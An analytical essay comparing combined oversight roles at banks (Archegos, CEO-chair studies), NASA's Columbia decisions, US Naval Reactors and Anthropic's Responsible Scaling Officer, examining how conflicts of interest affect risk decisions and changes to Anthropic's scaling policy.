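A committee of senior executives, which the investment bank's CRO co-chaired, discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021. It decided to ask Archegos for $250 million if talks made no progress by the middle of the following week. That was less than a fifth of what even the salesman's own, more lenient rules required. No committee member could later remember where the $250 million figure came from. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid out $2.4 billion of Archegos's earlier gains, with the risk department's approval.

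Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case well. The credit team had formal authority to set the limits, but it relied on the business for detailed information about Archegos's positions and even to run special stress tests. Separating the salesman from the client would have removed one obstacle, but the bank would still have needed senior risk officers who were willing to lose a client.

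Credit Suisse later separated the roles. It began reviewing senior managers who held two jobs, and after Warner left, it filled her posts separately. It hired a new CRO from Goldman Sachs and moved its head of internal audit to compliance, according to Halftermeyer in *Credit Suisse names chief compliance officer after twin scandals*.

### What the statistical studies measure

Larger samples can show whether the pattern holds beyond a few disasters. In a 2013 study of American bank holding companies, Ellul and Yerramilli found that those with stronger and more independent risk functions had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on the worst days. One of their measures of a CRO's standing is the CRO's pay divided by the chief executive's, since a board that pays its CRO well presumably listens to the CRO too.

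This measure would be misleading for a combined role. Suppose a chief executive earns $4 million, the finance chief $2 million and a separate CRO $1 million. The CRO's score is 25%. If the bank dismisses the CRO and gives her title to the finance chief, the score doubles to 50%, even though the bank no longer has an independent risk officer. Pay indicates how senior the risk officer is, but not whether she also has an earnings target.

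Gontarek and Belghitar (2020), in *CEO chairman controversy*, studied a different combination, in which the chief executive also chairs the board meant to supervise her. They examined the 140 largest US bank holding companies from 2012 to 2017, and one person held both posts in about half of the yearly observations. They compared observations with combined and separate roles, adjusting for size, deposits, lending, the chief executive's shareholding and several other factors.

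Banks whose chief executive also chaired the board had more bad loans, meaning loans on which borrowers had stopped paying properly. The share of their lending that had gone bad was 0.18 percentage points higher, a difference of about a fifth of the 0.87% average. These banks also spent about four cents more to earn each dollar of revenue.

The other results are less clear. Banks that combined the roles held 0.6 percentage points more capital, which Gontarek and Belghitar treat as support for greater risk-taking but which could equally reflect caution. They found no reliable link between combining the roles and a standard measure of how close a bank is to failure. They also report a weak positive link with tail risk, but their tail risk figures are mostly negative when their definition should make them positive. If the sign is reversed, the result would mean that banks that combined the roles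 had milder bad days.

They then separated out the banks that US law subjects to closer supervision because their failure could endanger the financial system. The table shows the estimated difference in bad loans between banks whose chief executive also chaired the board and other banks.

| Banks | Yearly observations | Difference in bad loans, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 499 | +0.18 |
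| Under closer supervision | 119 | −0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| Under ordinary supervision | 380 | +0.29 |

Gontarek and Belghitar conclude that close supervision can substitute for a separate chair. The estimate changes sign, rather than only losing significance as it could in a small sample. The gap between the two groups, 0.37 points, is about three times its standard error. However, the calculation appears to treat each year at the same bank as independent evidence. Banks seldom change who chairs the board, so six years of data on one bank provide much less evidence than data on six banks, and the true uncertainty is larger.

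The closely supervised banks were also much bigger than the rest. 88% of them had a risk committee on the board, compared with 64% of the others, and their CROs had been with the bank for an average of 12 years, compared with 8. Any of these differences might explain why the link with bad loans disappears. 80% of the closely supervised banks had a combined chief executive and chair, compared with 44% of the others, so supervisors evidently tolerated the arrangement.

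The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Riskier banks might choose to combine the posts, so Gontarek and Belghitar tried to isolate the effect by using the chief executive's age. Older chief executives are more likely to be chair as well, and the method assumes that their age affects bad loans in no other way. It gives a difference of 0.95 points, which is hard to believe because it exceeds the average bank's entire stock of bad loans. Another method, which accounts for each bank's bad loans in the previous year, gives 0.10. The direction of the difference is the same across these methods, but its size is very uncertain.

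However, Gontarek and Belghitar cite a study of 130 American savings institutions in the 1980s that found those with separate posts were more likely to fail, and two studies that found the same for bank holding companies. This may be because a single strong leader can act faster in a crisis, or because struggling banks split the posts to satisfy their critics.

None of this evidence measures the effect of having one person serve as both CFO and CRO. A bank can combine the chief executive and chair roles while keeping its risk officer independent, or have its CFO run risk under an independent chair. In both arrangements, someone supervises decisions she helped to make, so the results give some reason to expect harm from a CFO who doubles as CRO, but no usable estimate of how much.

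### Why a simple comparison would mislead

A study that simply compared banks with and without combined risk posts could easily make combining them look safe, because the banks that combine them are small and simple and may fail less often for other reasons.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 simple banks and 1,000 complex ones, 2% of the simple banks and 10% of the complex ones fail over ten years if they keep the posts separate. Combining the posts raises the risk by half, to 3% and 15%. If 800 of the simple banks but only 100 of the complex ones combine the posts, 39 of those 900 banks fail (24 simple and 15 complex), or about 4%. Of the 1,100 that keep the posts separate, 94 fail (4 simple and 90 complex), or about 9%. The banks that combine the posts fail about half as often, even though combining them raises the risk of failure at each one.

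Adjusting for size would correct some of this, but one bank with $3 billion of assets may lend to local farmers while another runs payment accounts for dozens of technology firms. The second is more likely to hire a separate CRO because its business is riskier. Choice Financial recruited its new risk chief partly because it wanted to provide more banking services through other companies. A study that adjusted only for size would attribute the second bank's extra risk to its CRO.

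This may help to explain some puzzling results in *Risk Governance*, Afaneh's 2023 doctoral thesis on 241 American commercial banks between 2016 and 2019. Banks with a CRO did not have significantly lower credit, regulatory or insolvency risk than banks without one. Among banks with a CRO, those with more powerful CROs had more credit risk. Afaneh takes this to mean that powerful officers are better able to manage such risk, but riskier banks may appoint more powerful officers. Banks with longer-serving CROs had lower credit risk, which could be because those CROs were more experienced or because risk officers tend to lose their jobs after large losses.

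The official inquiries have the opposite bias, because governments and boards commission them only after something has gone badly wrong. The inquiries into Barings and Credit Suisse show how a second job can hide a danger or weaken the response to it, but not how often that happens, because nobody investigates a bank whose credit chief also ran risk for ten years without a serious loss.

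## What do spaceflight and naval reactors show about combined roles?

Unlike the bankers in combined roles, NASA's space shuttle managers and the head of the US Navy's reactor programme had no profits or clients to protect, but they did have to both deliver a technology and judge its dangers. NASA lost two shuttles and their crews, while the Navy's programme has a long record without a reactor accident.

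### A piece of foam and the next launch

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

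Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which dealt with problems during the flight. She was also a launch integration manager for the next mission, STS-114, due about a month later. NASA's rules required it to solve serious problems before flying again, so if her team found the foam dangerous, she would probably have to delay her own launch. That delay could hold up a part of the International Space Station that headquarters wanted launched by 19 February 2004. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare days, and managers already expected to miss the date by a month or two.

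Foam had also come off during a flight in October 2002 and hit a booster rocket. Managers classified that foam loss as less serious than similar earlier ones and let the next shuttle fly. When Ham reread their reasoning during Columbia's flight, she emailed her boss, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, that it "was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the review that accepted it, and neither had objected. Her questions that week were mostly about whether NASA could still justify the next launch.

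Part of the reasoning, as Ham summarised it, was that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. That is weak evidence, because even if foam had a one in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a one in three chance of completing 112 flights safely.

### Three requests for pictures

Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The head of the group studying the launch film asked a launch manager for pictures on 17 January. On 21 January, a contractor's manager raised the idea with another shuttle manager on behalf of the engineers analysing the strike, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired that team, emailed a request to his own superiors.

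Two managers contacted the Defense Department, but on 22 January NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none knew of one, but she did not ask the engineers doing the analysis. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the photographs would interrupt its science experiments. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

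That July, Ham said she had never received a formal request and had accepted the results of an analysis led by Boeing (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). The first claim is plausible, since the requests were made by telephone and through the engineering department. But she had stopped an inquiry without finding out who wanted it, and her other job gave her a reason not to try very hard to find out.

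The engineers then had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they could hardly do without already having them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this inverted the burden of proof, because managers should have asked for evidence that the shuttle was safe. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

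Meanwhile, the engineers estimated the damage with a formula that had been tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200. The formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it had overestimated damage in the tests. They concluded that they could not show a danger, and stressed how uncertain they were. When another manager summarised their work for Ham's team, he mentioned the uncertainty at the end, and nobody on the team asked for a written analysis.

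Ham's second job can't explain all of this. Other managers without that job also dismissed the danger, and the engineers' analysis gave her some support. She and her colleagues believed, without having studied the question, that nobody could repair a damaged shuttle or rescue its crew. Her conflict of interest probably mattered most in the decision about the pictures, which would have taken little effort to get and might have revealed the damage.

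### Safety staff on the programme's budget

NASA had separate safety officers, but they did not help in the case of Columbia. Two of them, including the agency's most senior one, heard that someone might want pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Neither followed up, and the senior one deferred to the shuttle's managers. Credit Suisse's risk department similarly deferred to the business.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but gave it no direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for money, so a programme could in effect decide how much safety work to "buy". Reviews in 1990, 1999 and 2002 all criticised the safety staff's lack of independence.

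One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles, covering the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He organised headquarters' safety review before each launch while also advising the shuttle programme manager on safety, so he was reviewing his own work. His conflict was milder than Ham's because he had no launch date to meet, but NASA lost a second opinion by giving him all four posts.

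The programme manager combined the most roles, answering for cost, schedule and overall shuttle safety with a safety staff of one. His programme also controlled technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA listed 4,222 parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

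The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick, explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an abnormal event and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

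Such an authority, rather than the shuttle's managers, would have classified the foam loss of October 2002, and could have insisted on a fix before the next flight. But it would have needed its own engineers. The board found that NASA's safety staff could not do detailed analysis themselves, so in meetings they usually faced people who knew more than they did.

NASA created a technical authority, in which engineers outside the programme's chain of command ruled on departures from technical standards. In comments that SpaceRef published, reviewers of NASA's wider recovery wrote that its leaders had concentrated on the 15 changes the board wanted before the next flight and had missed chances to fix the organisational problems behind them. The reviewers acknowledged the advantage of hindsight. They wrote before the shuttle flew again, so they could not judge how the new arrangements worked in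 practice.

### One admiral for the reactor and its safety

Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Powering the Navy* describes this as "cradle-to-grave responsibility", from design to maintenance. The programme belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, which the administration is part of.

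A 1982 executive order by President Reagan set out the position of director of the naval nuclear propulsion programme. The president must approve the director's appointment to an eight-year term, which the Navy and Energy secretaries can end early only if they both agree (Reagan Library, 1982). The order also requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion (U.S. Code, 2023). One person must head the programme in both departments, and a later law gives that person direct access to the energy secretary (U.S. Code, *50 USC 2406*).

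The director of Naval Reactors has a combined role, answering for producing reactors, paying for them and keeping them safe. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists radiation controls and nuclear safeguards among Naval Reactors' duties, along with purchasing and financial management. The National Nuclear Security Administration has also said that the director's office directly supervises the programme's two atomic power laboratories.

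By 2003 the nuclear Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. If the true risk were one accident in 2,000 reactor-years, which in a fleet of 100 reactors would mean an accident every 20 years on average, there would be only about a 6% chance of a record that clean. The record is therefore good evidence that the Navy's risk is lower. Houston (2026), the head of the programme, told a Senate subcommittee that its principles had ensured safe operation for nearly eight decades, though this is the programme's own assessment. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, Thresher and Scorpion, but the board counted these as failures of the submarine fleet, not as reactor accidents.

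### Why investigators admired a combined role

The board that worried about combined authority at NASA admired Naval Reactors, which combines different roles. The shuttle programme put schedule, cost and technical requirements under one manager. In the Navy, the managers who handle a ship's cost and schedule can't waive the technical requirements, which belong to a separate technical authority. That authority is also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office that only monitors.

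At Naval Reactors, the people with the technical knowledge also have the power to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have both formal and real authority. This removes a problem NASA had, in which the engineers who understood the foam had to rely on managers who didn't understand it to order the pictures.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also praised the programme's habits. The programme's leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, management itself has to examine it critically. Contractors send written, peer-reviewed recommendations, whereas NASA often relied on presentation slides. Since 1996 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's Challenger accident.

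Two things weaken this praise a little. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, five people from the programme served on the board's analysis and support team. The board also picked its models for their good records and did not look for organisations with the same structure that had failed, so it couldn't tell how often the structure works.

The board's other models relied more on separate checkers. Under SUBSAFE, a programme the Navy began after losing Thresher, a separate organisation verifies that submarines meet their safety requirements. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, checks rockets for the Air Force before launch and has no schedule or budget to protect. The board reported that 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But the figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and the launches may also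 have differed in their rockets and customers.

### What explains the difference

Control of the schedule is probably the most important difference. Ham would have had to disrupt her own launch plan to treat the foam as dangerous. The head of Naval Reactors usually faces a deadline that someone else wants, which is easier to refuse, though the pressure still exists. The Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in June that a U.S. House committee feared a faster timetable for a new nuclear-powered warship would strain the supply of reactors. The committee noted that reactors typically take six to eight years to produce. If the director were also responsible for delivering that warship, his position would be much closer to Ham's.

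Those production times also show why an eight-year term helps. A director who orders a reactor early in the term will probably still be there when it is finished and will have to deal with the results of any shortcuts, though flaws that take decades to appear will fall to a successor. Ham, by contrast, would have faced the consequences of a delay within weeks. The term also protects a director who annoys the Navy, because the Navy secretary can't end it without the energy secretary's agreement.

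Technical expertise helps only within its own field. Shuttle managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as an expert on the heat shield, who told them any damage would be a maintenance matter. He knew the tiles well but was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam may have hit. A law that requires a reactor specialist to run a reactor programme reduces this danger, though a director could still be overconfident about something new.

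Outside review explains only part of the difference in safety between NASA and Naval Reactors. NASA had many outside reviewers who kept finding the same weakness, but they couldn't make the agency act. At Naval Reactors, much of the challenge to decisions comes from inside, including from laboratories that the director supervises. Its safety therefore depends heavily on each director continuing to welcome disagreement, which an executive order can't guarantee.

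Neither Ham nor the admiral stood to make a fortune from going faster. That makes Columbia more worrying for companies, because a deadline alone was enough to distort judgment. But the two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The technologies also differed, and NASA had far less operating experience to learn from than the Navy, since the shuttles had spent only about three years in orbit altogether by 2003.

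### A company that sells what it oversees

The shuttle case applies fairly directly to an AI company. Suppose a model behaves strangely in a safety test, and the co-founder who decides whether this is serious also leads the team waiting to train the next model. If engineers need her approval to use computing time for an investigation, they are in Rocha's position. Unlike Ham, she also has a financial stake in the answer.

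Naval Reactors is harder for an AI company to copy. The government owns the reactors and its sailors live beside them, so it would suffer much of the harm from an accident. An accident at an AI company may mostly harm outsiders, as in the earlier launch example, and the company may lose customers to a competitor if it waits. The Navy also has decades of written requirements and a record of the reason for each one. An AI developer has few settled requirements for its technical authority to enforce, so more depends on the judgment of whoever holds the post.

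A founder may have the technical depth and long tenure of a Naval Reactors director. But her tenure usually comes from shares or voting rights, which protect her even when she ignores colleagues who want a slower launch. The director has no ownership stake, and two secretaries acting together can remove him.

To follow the Navy's example, a company would have to let someone else set launch dates and revenue targets, while the founder kept control of technical standards and the power to refuse a launch. Even then, she would want her research to succeed, and her shares would still gain from a launch.

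## How does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer role work?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can refuse a launch and shares the final decision on a model's risks with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The first two RSOs were co-founders who kept senior technical jobs while they held the post.

Anthropic's decisions since 2023 offer some evidence of whether a founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) uses his authority to hold models back or finds reasons to approve them, but the company seldom discloses what the RSO himself did.

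### Two technical chiefs

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It included a promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as his successor. Schuett typically puts the chief technology officer and chief science officer at the top of an AI company's first line.

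McCandlish went back to focusing on his job as chief technology officer. At the same time, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams that carry out the policy, which suggests that the job had become too big for an executive to do on the side. A full-time deputy helps with the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe, because she can spend all week reading test results. The conflict of interest remains, because the RSO still makes the decision.

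The RSP describes the post without naming its holder, so it doesn't settle whether Kaplan was still RSO in December 2026.

### How a model gets approved

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and write the report, and other employees criticise it. The report and the criticism then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

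Afterwards, the two executives send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is separate from the shareholders and can elect a majority of the directors. The two executives can approve the risk alone unless a large part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that competitors' models would pose much of the same risk anyway. In that case, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

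Anthropic has also changed when the board and the Trust learn of deployment decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the CEO and RSO to share a decision to deploy a model with both bodies before going ahead. Now they share it promptly after approving a Risk Report, and Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. A director could once have objected before the launch, but might now learn of the decision too late. The regular briefings that Anthropic promised the Trust in April 2026 partly make up for this.

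Neither version specifies what happens if the CEO and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto. If the CEO's view prevails, the RSO is only a senior adviser. A disagreement would settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't reported one.

Even with a veto, two founders may catch few of each other's mistakes, because people who built a company together and own shares in it are unlikely to make independent errors. If each missed 20 flaws out of 100, as in the earlier example, and the correlation between their errors were 0.8, they would both miss about 17 of the same flaws, so the second founder would catch only about three more.

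When the 2024 version of the policy came out, some readers complained that Anthropic's safety now depended on the judgment of two men with a stake in the outcome. Others pointed out that the CEO and RSO could only accept or reject a case that staff had made. If staff couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it. This limits what the two can do, but staff write their case for people who can interpret the policy and may also decide what the staff work on next.

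### Which line the officer belongs to

Version 3.4 lists six duties for the RSO. The table shows where each belongs in the three lines model and what happens when the RSO also leads research.

| Duty | Line | Effect if the RSO leads research |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes to the policy | Second | He helps write the limits on his own work |
| Approve development and deployment decisions | First | He approves models that his own researchers built |
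| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Second | Little conflict, unless his research depends on the contract |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including resources | Both | He can assign staff quickly, but may have to take them from his own projects |
| Receive and deal with reports of noncompliance | Second | Some reports will be about his own teams |
| Make judgment calls on what the policy means | Second | He decides what the limits require of him |

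Approving a launch is a first-line responsibility because the person who approves it accepts the risk on the company's behalf. Campos and colleagues wanted risk executives to stay out of such decisions for this reason. The power only to veto a launch would belong to the second line. The Responsible Scaling Officer role therefore mixes the two lines even if its holder has no other job, and it becomes a fully combined role when he also runs research.

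The RSO's duties were slightly different in May 2025, when he was responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure the policy was well designed and carried out. The current version of the policy makes him responsible only for carrying it out. He also used to have a personal duty to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk. That duty now falls on the company as a whole.

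The text also no longer includes two powers that let the RSO, acting alone, be more careful than the rules required. He could order a full assessment of a model that the normal rules would have let through with a lighter check. If a model fell just below a danger threshold, he could also limit its further training until stronger protections were ready. An RSO could presumably still ask for either, but would no longer have a written right to insist.

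The RSP describes the RSO's post in detail but includes very little about who holds it. Version 3.4 does not bar the RSO from running research or product development. It also does not require the board to approve his appointment, pay or removal, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends for a bank's CRO. Nothing in the policy prevents a CEO from replacing an RSO who refuses to sign. A CEO would find it much harder to quietly replace a co-founder than a hired officer, which is an advantage of choosing a founder.

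Anthropic sets a much stricter conflict-of-interest standard for external reviewers of its Risk Reports than for the RSO. Reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organisation, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The RSO can own any number of shares, even though his judgment counts for more than a reviewer's.

### A threshold that depends on interpretation

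The duty to interpret the policy matters because some of Anthropic's strictest commitments apply only to models that it calls "highly capable", meaning they can automate AI research to a certain degree. If a model meets that definition and Anthropic has cut important information from the public Risk Report, the company must have an outsider review the full version. Its promises to delay development in certain situations also apply only to such models.

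A model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused the rate of AI progress to double. To count as a doubling, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much.

Suppose progress on some index never exceeded 10 points a year before AI began to help, and would have slowed to 6 by now without AI. With AI's help, progress is 13 points a year. That is more than double the 6 points Anthropic would otherwise expect, but the model stays below the threshold, which is double the old record, or 20 points a year.

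According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A figure like that would be close to the threshold if measured against the first baseline alone, but could be far below it if measured against both.

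The threshold is meant to catch a takeoff in AI progress. Anthropic revised it in July, reasoning that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress will probably continue at its usual pace. That argument is sensible, but so was the finance chief's argument for assuming that depositors would stay for three years, and the difficulty is the same in both cases. Under the RSP, the CEO and RSO propose changes like this one, and the RSO interprets the new text. If the RSO is also the chief science officer, he is ruling on how much AI has sped up his own department's work.

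Two differences favour Anthropic. The board has to approve changes to the RSP after consulting the Trust, whereas the finance chief changed her assumption alone. Anthropic also publishes each change with a log of the reasons, so outsiders can argue with it.

### What happens to a complaint

Suppose an engineer suspects that a colleague tested a model carelessly, so that it would look less able to help with a biological weapon. She wants to report this as a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

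Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee could complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO might already have approved the results in question, and if he also led research, the colleague involved might work for him. The policy promised a way to take complaints about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors.

In December 2025 Anthropic published the procedure behind that promise. The RSO still received ordinary reports, and reports about the RSO went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She had no research to protect, but like the RSO she is a co-founder, and her brother is the CEO, with whom the RSO shared the decision.

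AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, examined the procedure. Staff could report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX, and people at partner organisations that test Anthropic's models also seemed to be covered. The procedure applied only to suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic told staff that separate policies dealt with other kinds of wrongdoing, but it hadn't published them.

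Anthropic (2026) says it expanded its channels for reporting breaches in February 2026 and posted the new procedure in March. Staff can now also ask informally whether something would count as a breach, which may help those who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone. Under version 3.4, staff can choose who receives a report, and the options must include at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

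The company must then investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and record what it finds. Every quarter, it must tell the board about all reports, whether or not it found them to be true. This is probably the biggest improvement. Under version 2.2, the RSO regularly updated the board on substantial cases and overall trends, so he had a good deal of say over what counted as substantial. If the board hears about every complaint, that includes any an officer dismisses too easily.

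The RSP doesn't specify who decides whether a report is true. It doesn't require the director who receives a complaint about the RSO to be independent of the founders. It also provides no special route for a complaint about the CEO, and any other executive the engineer chooses probably reports to him.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic recognises that its leaders could be a source of danger. It recommends industry-wide controls on what employees can do with the most powerful models, "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged technical staff. These controls would very likely cover an RSO who is also chief science officer. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unless its competitors do too.

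### The shortfalls of the first year

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the RSP after a year and published the results in October 2024. It reported four shortfalls, all from the period when McCandlish was RSO:

- It finished one set of tests three days late. The policy required tests every three months.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring a change to the policy first.
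- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- The tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model would remain safe if the company scaled it up sixfold.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This seems right for the late tests and the changed tasks. The third is more serious than it sounds, because one of the missing techniques, best-of-N, gives a model several tries at a task and keeps the best result. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who gives it one try might conclude that it can't reliably do something dangerous, while a determined user could keep asking. Anthropic believed that it hadn't underestimated its models by much. The internal report on the tests had mentioned the limitation, so whoever approved the report could have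 seen it.

Anthropic fixed three of the four problems at least partly by changing the policy. It extended the time between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also cleared up the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and acknowledged in the policy that nobody could yet measure the sixfold margin with confidence. For the fourth problem, the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice, by keeping track of such gaps.

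An independent officer might have recommended the same changes, since it makes little sense to keep a rule that produces worse tests. But when the people bound by a rule break it slightly, judge the breach harmless and then relax the rule, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was bad or merely inconvenient, or whether the founder was careful. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it published the shortfalls when nobody outside the company had noticed them.

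### Claude Opus 4 and a promise about the next level

Kaplan faced his first big test as RSO in May 2025. The RSP sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, and until then Anthropic had run all its models under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic expected the security part alone to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4, and accepted the cost of the extra protections, because its testers had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. As a research chief with a new product to launch, Kaplan had reasons to play down the danger, but he told TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like Covid.

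However, Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. It launched Claude Opus 4 without fully doing so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The policy listed the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated.

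Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025, before it launched the model, so the launch didn't break its rules. It disclosed the change in the policy's change log, explaining that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, though few people read change logs. Kaplan was RSO at the time, and under the policy the proposal for the change had to come from the CEO and the RSO.

Another change took effect on 14 May, shortly before the launch. ASL-3 had been supposed to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by most employees. Version 2.2 removed this requirement for insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger with this model came from large numbers of ordinary users, and that the few employees capable of stealing it made little difference. Although this reasoning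 is plausible, a decision to narrow a standard just before having to meet it should have an independent critic. The officer who would normally be that critic was one of the two people who proposed the change.

### The end of the promise to pause

The most important change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP dropped an unconditional promise made in earlier versions. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. For example, under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until it had that security.

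Anthropic's stated reason is that the overall danger from AI depends on every developer, so if the careful ones paused, the careless ones would set the pace of development. Suppose a careful company creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe and a careless competitor creates a 5% chance, for a total of roughly 7%. If the careful company pauses and the competitor takes over its customers and best researchers, only the competitor's risk remains. The pause increases the total if that risk rises from 5% to 8%, but reduces it if the risk rises only to 6%.

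Nobody can measure how much a competitor's risk would rise, so the answer depends on judgment, and the CEO and RSO had a large financial interest in one answer. Under version 2.2, they had to propose the change together, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the Trust. Kaplan, who as RSO was responsible for seeing that Anthropic kept its promise to pause, also publicly defended dropping it.

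A separate RSO might not have changed the outcome. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required protections if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. A separate officer could have found the argument about competitors convincing, or a board that agreed with the CEO could have overruled the officer. But the officer would at least have had a reason to make the opposite case to the directors. By Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning, a board learns less when both people bringing it a proposal want it to pass. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone argued for keeping the pledge.

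The new version still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong protections. In the second case, Anthropic would wait until its own protections were at least as good.

The CEO and RSO also need approval from the board and the Trust when the argument about competitors plays a major part in the case for a particular model. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest in the policy. The requirement's weakness is that the CEO and RSO are the first to judge how big a part the argument plays.

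### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that would make model weights harder to steal. Amodei called the delays costly.

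The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.

This pause is the best evidence so far for putting founders in charge of safety. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and its new shareholders gave it a strong reason to launch products. The RSP did not require it to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. An appointed risk officer would have struggled to get such a pause approved.

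But the decision is evidence about founders, and perhaps about this chief executive, more than about the RSO. The press accounts describe it as Amodei's or the company's and don't mention the RSO, who may have proposed it, supported it or merely gone along with it. A CEO can order a pause without holding any safety post, so Anthropic could have done the same with an independent RSO, who might even have asked for it sooner.

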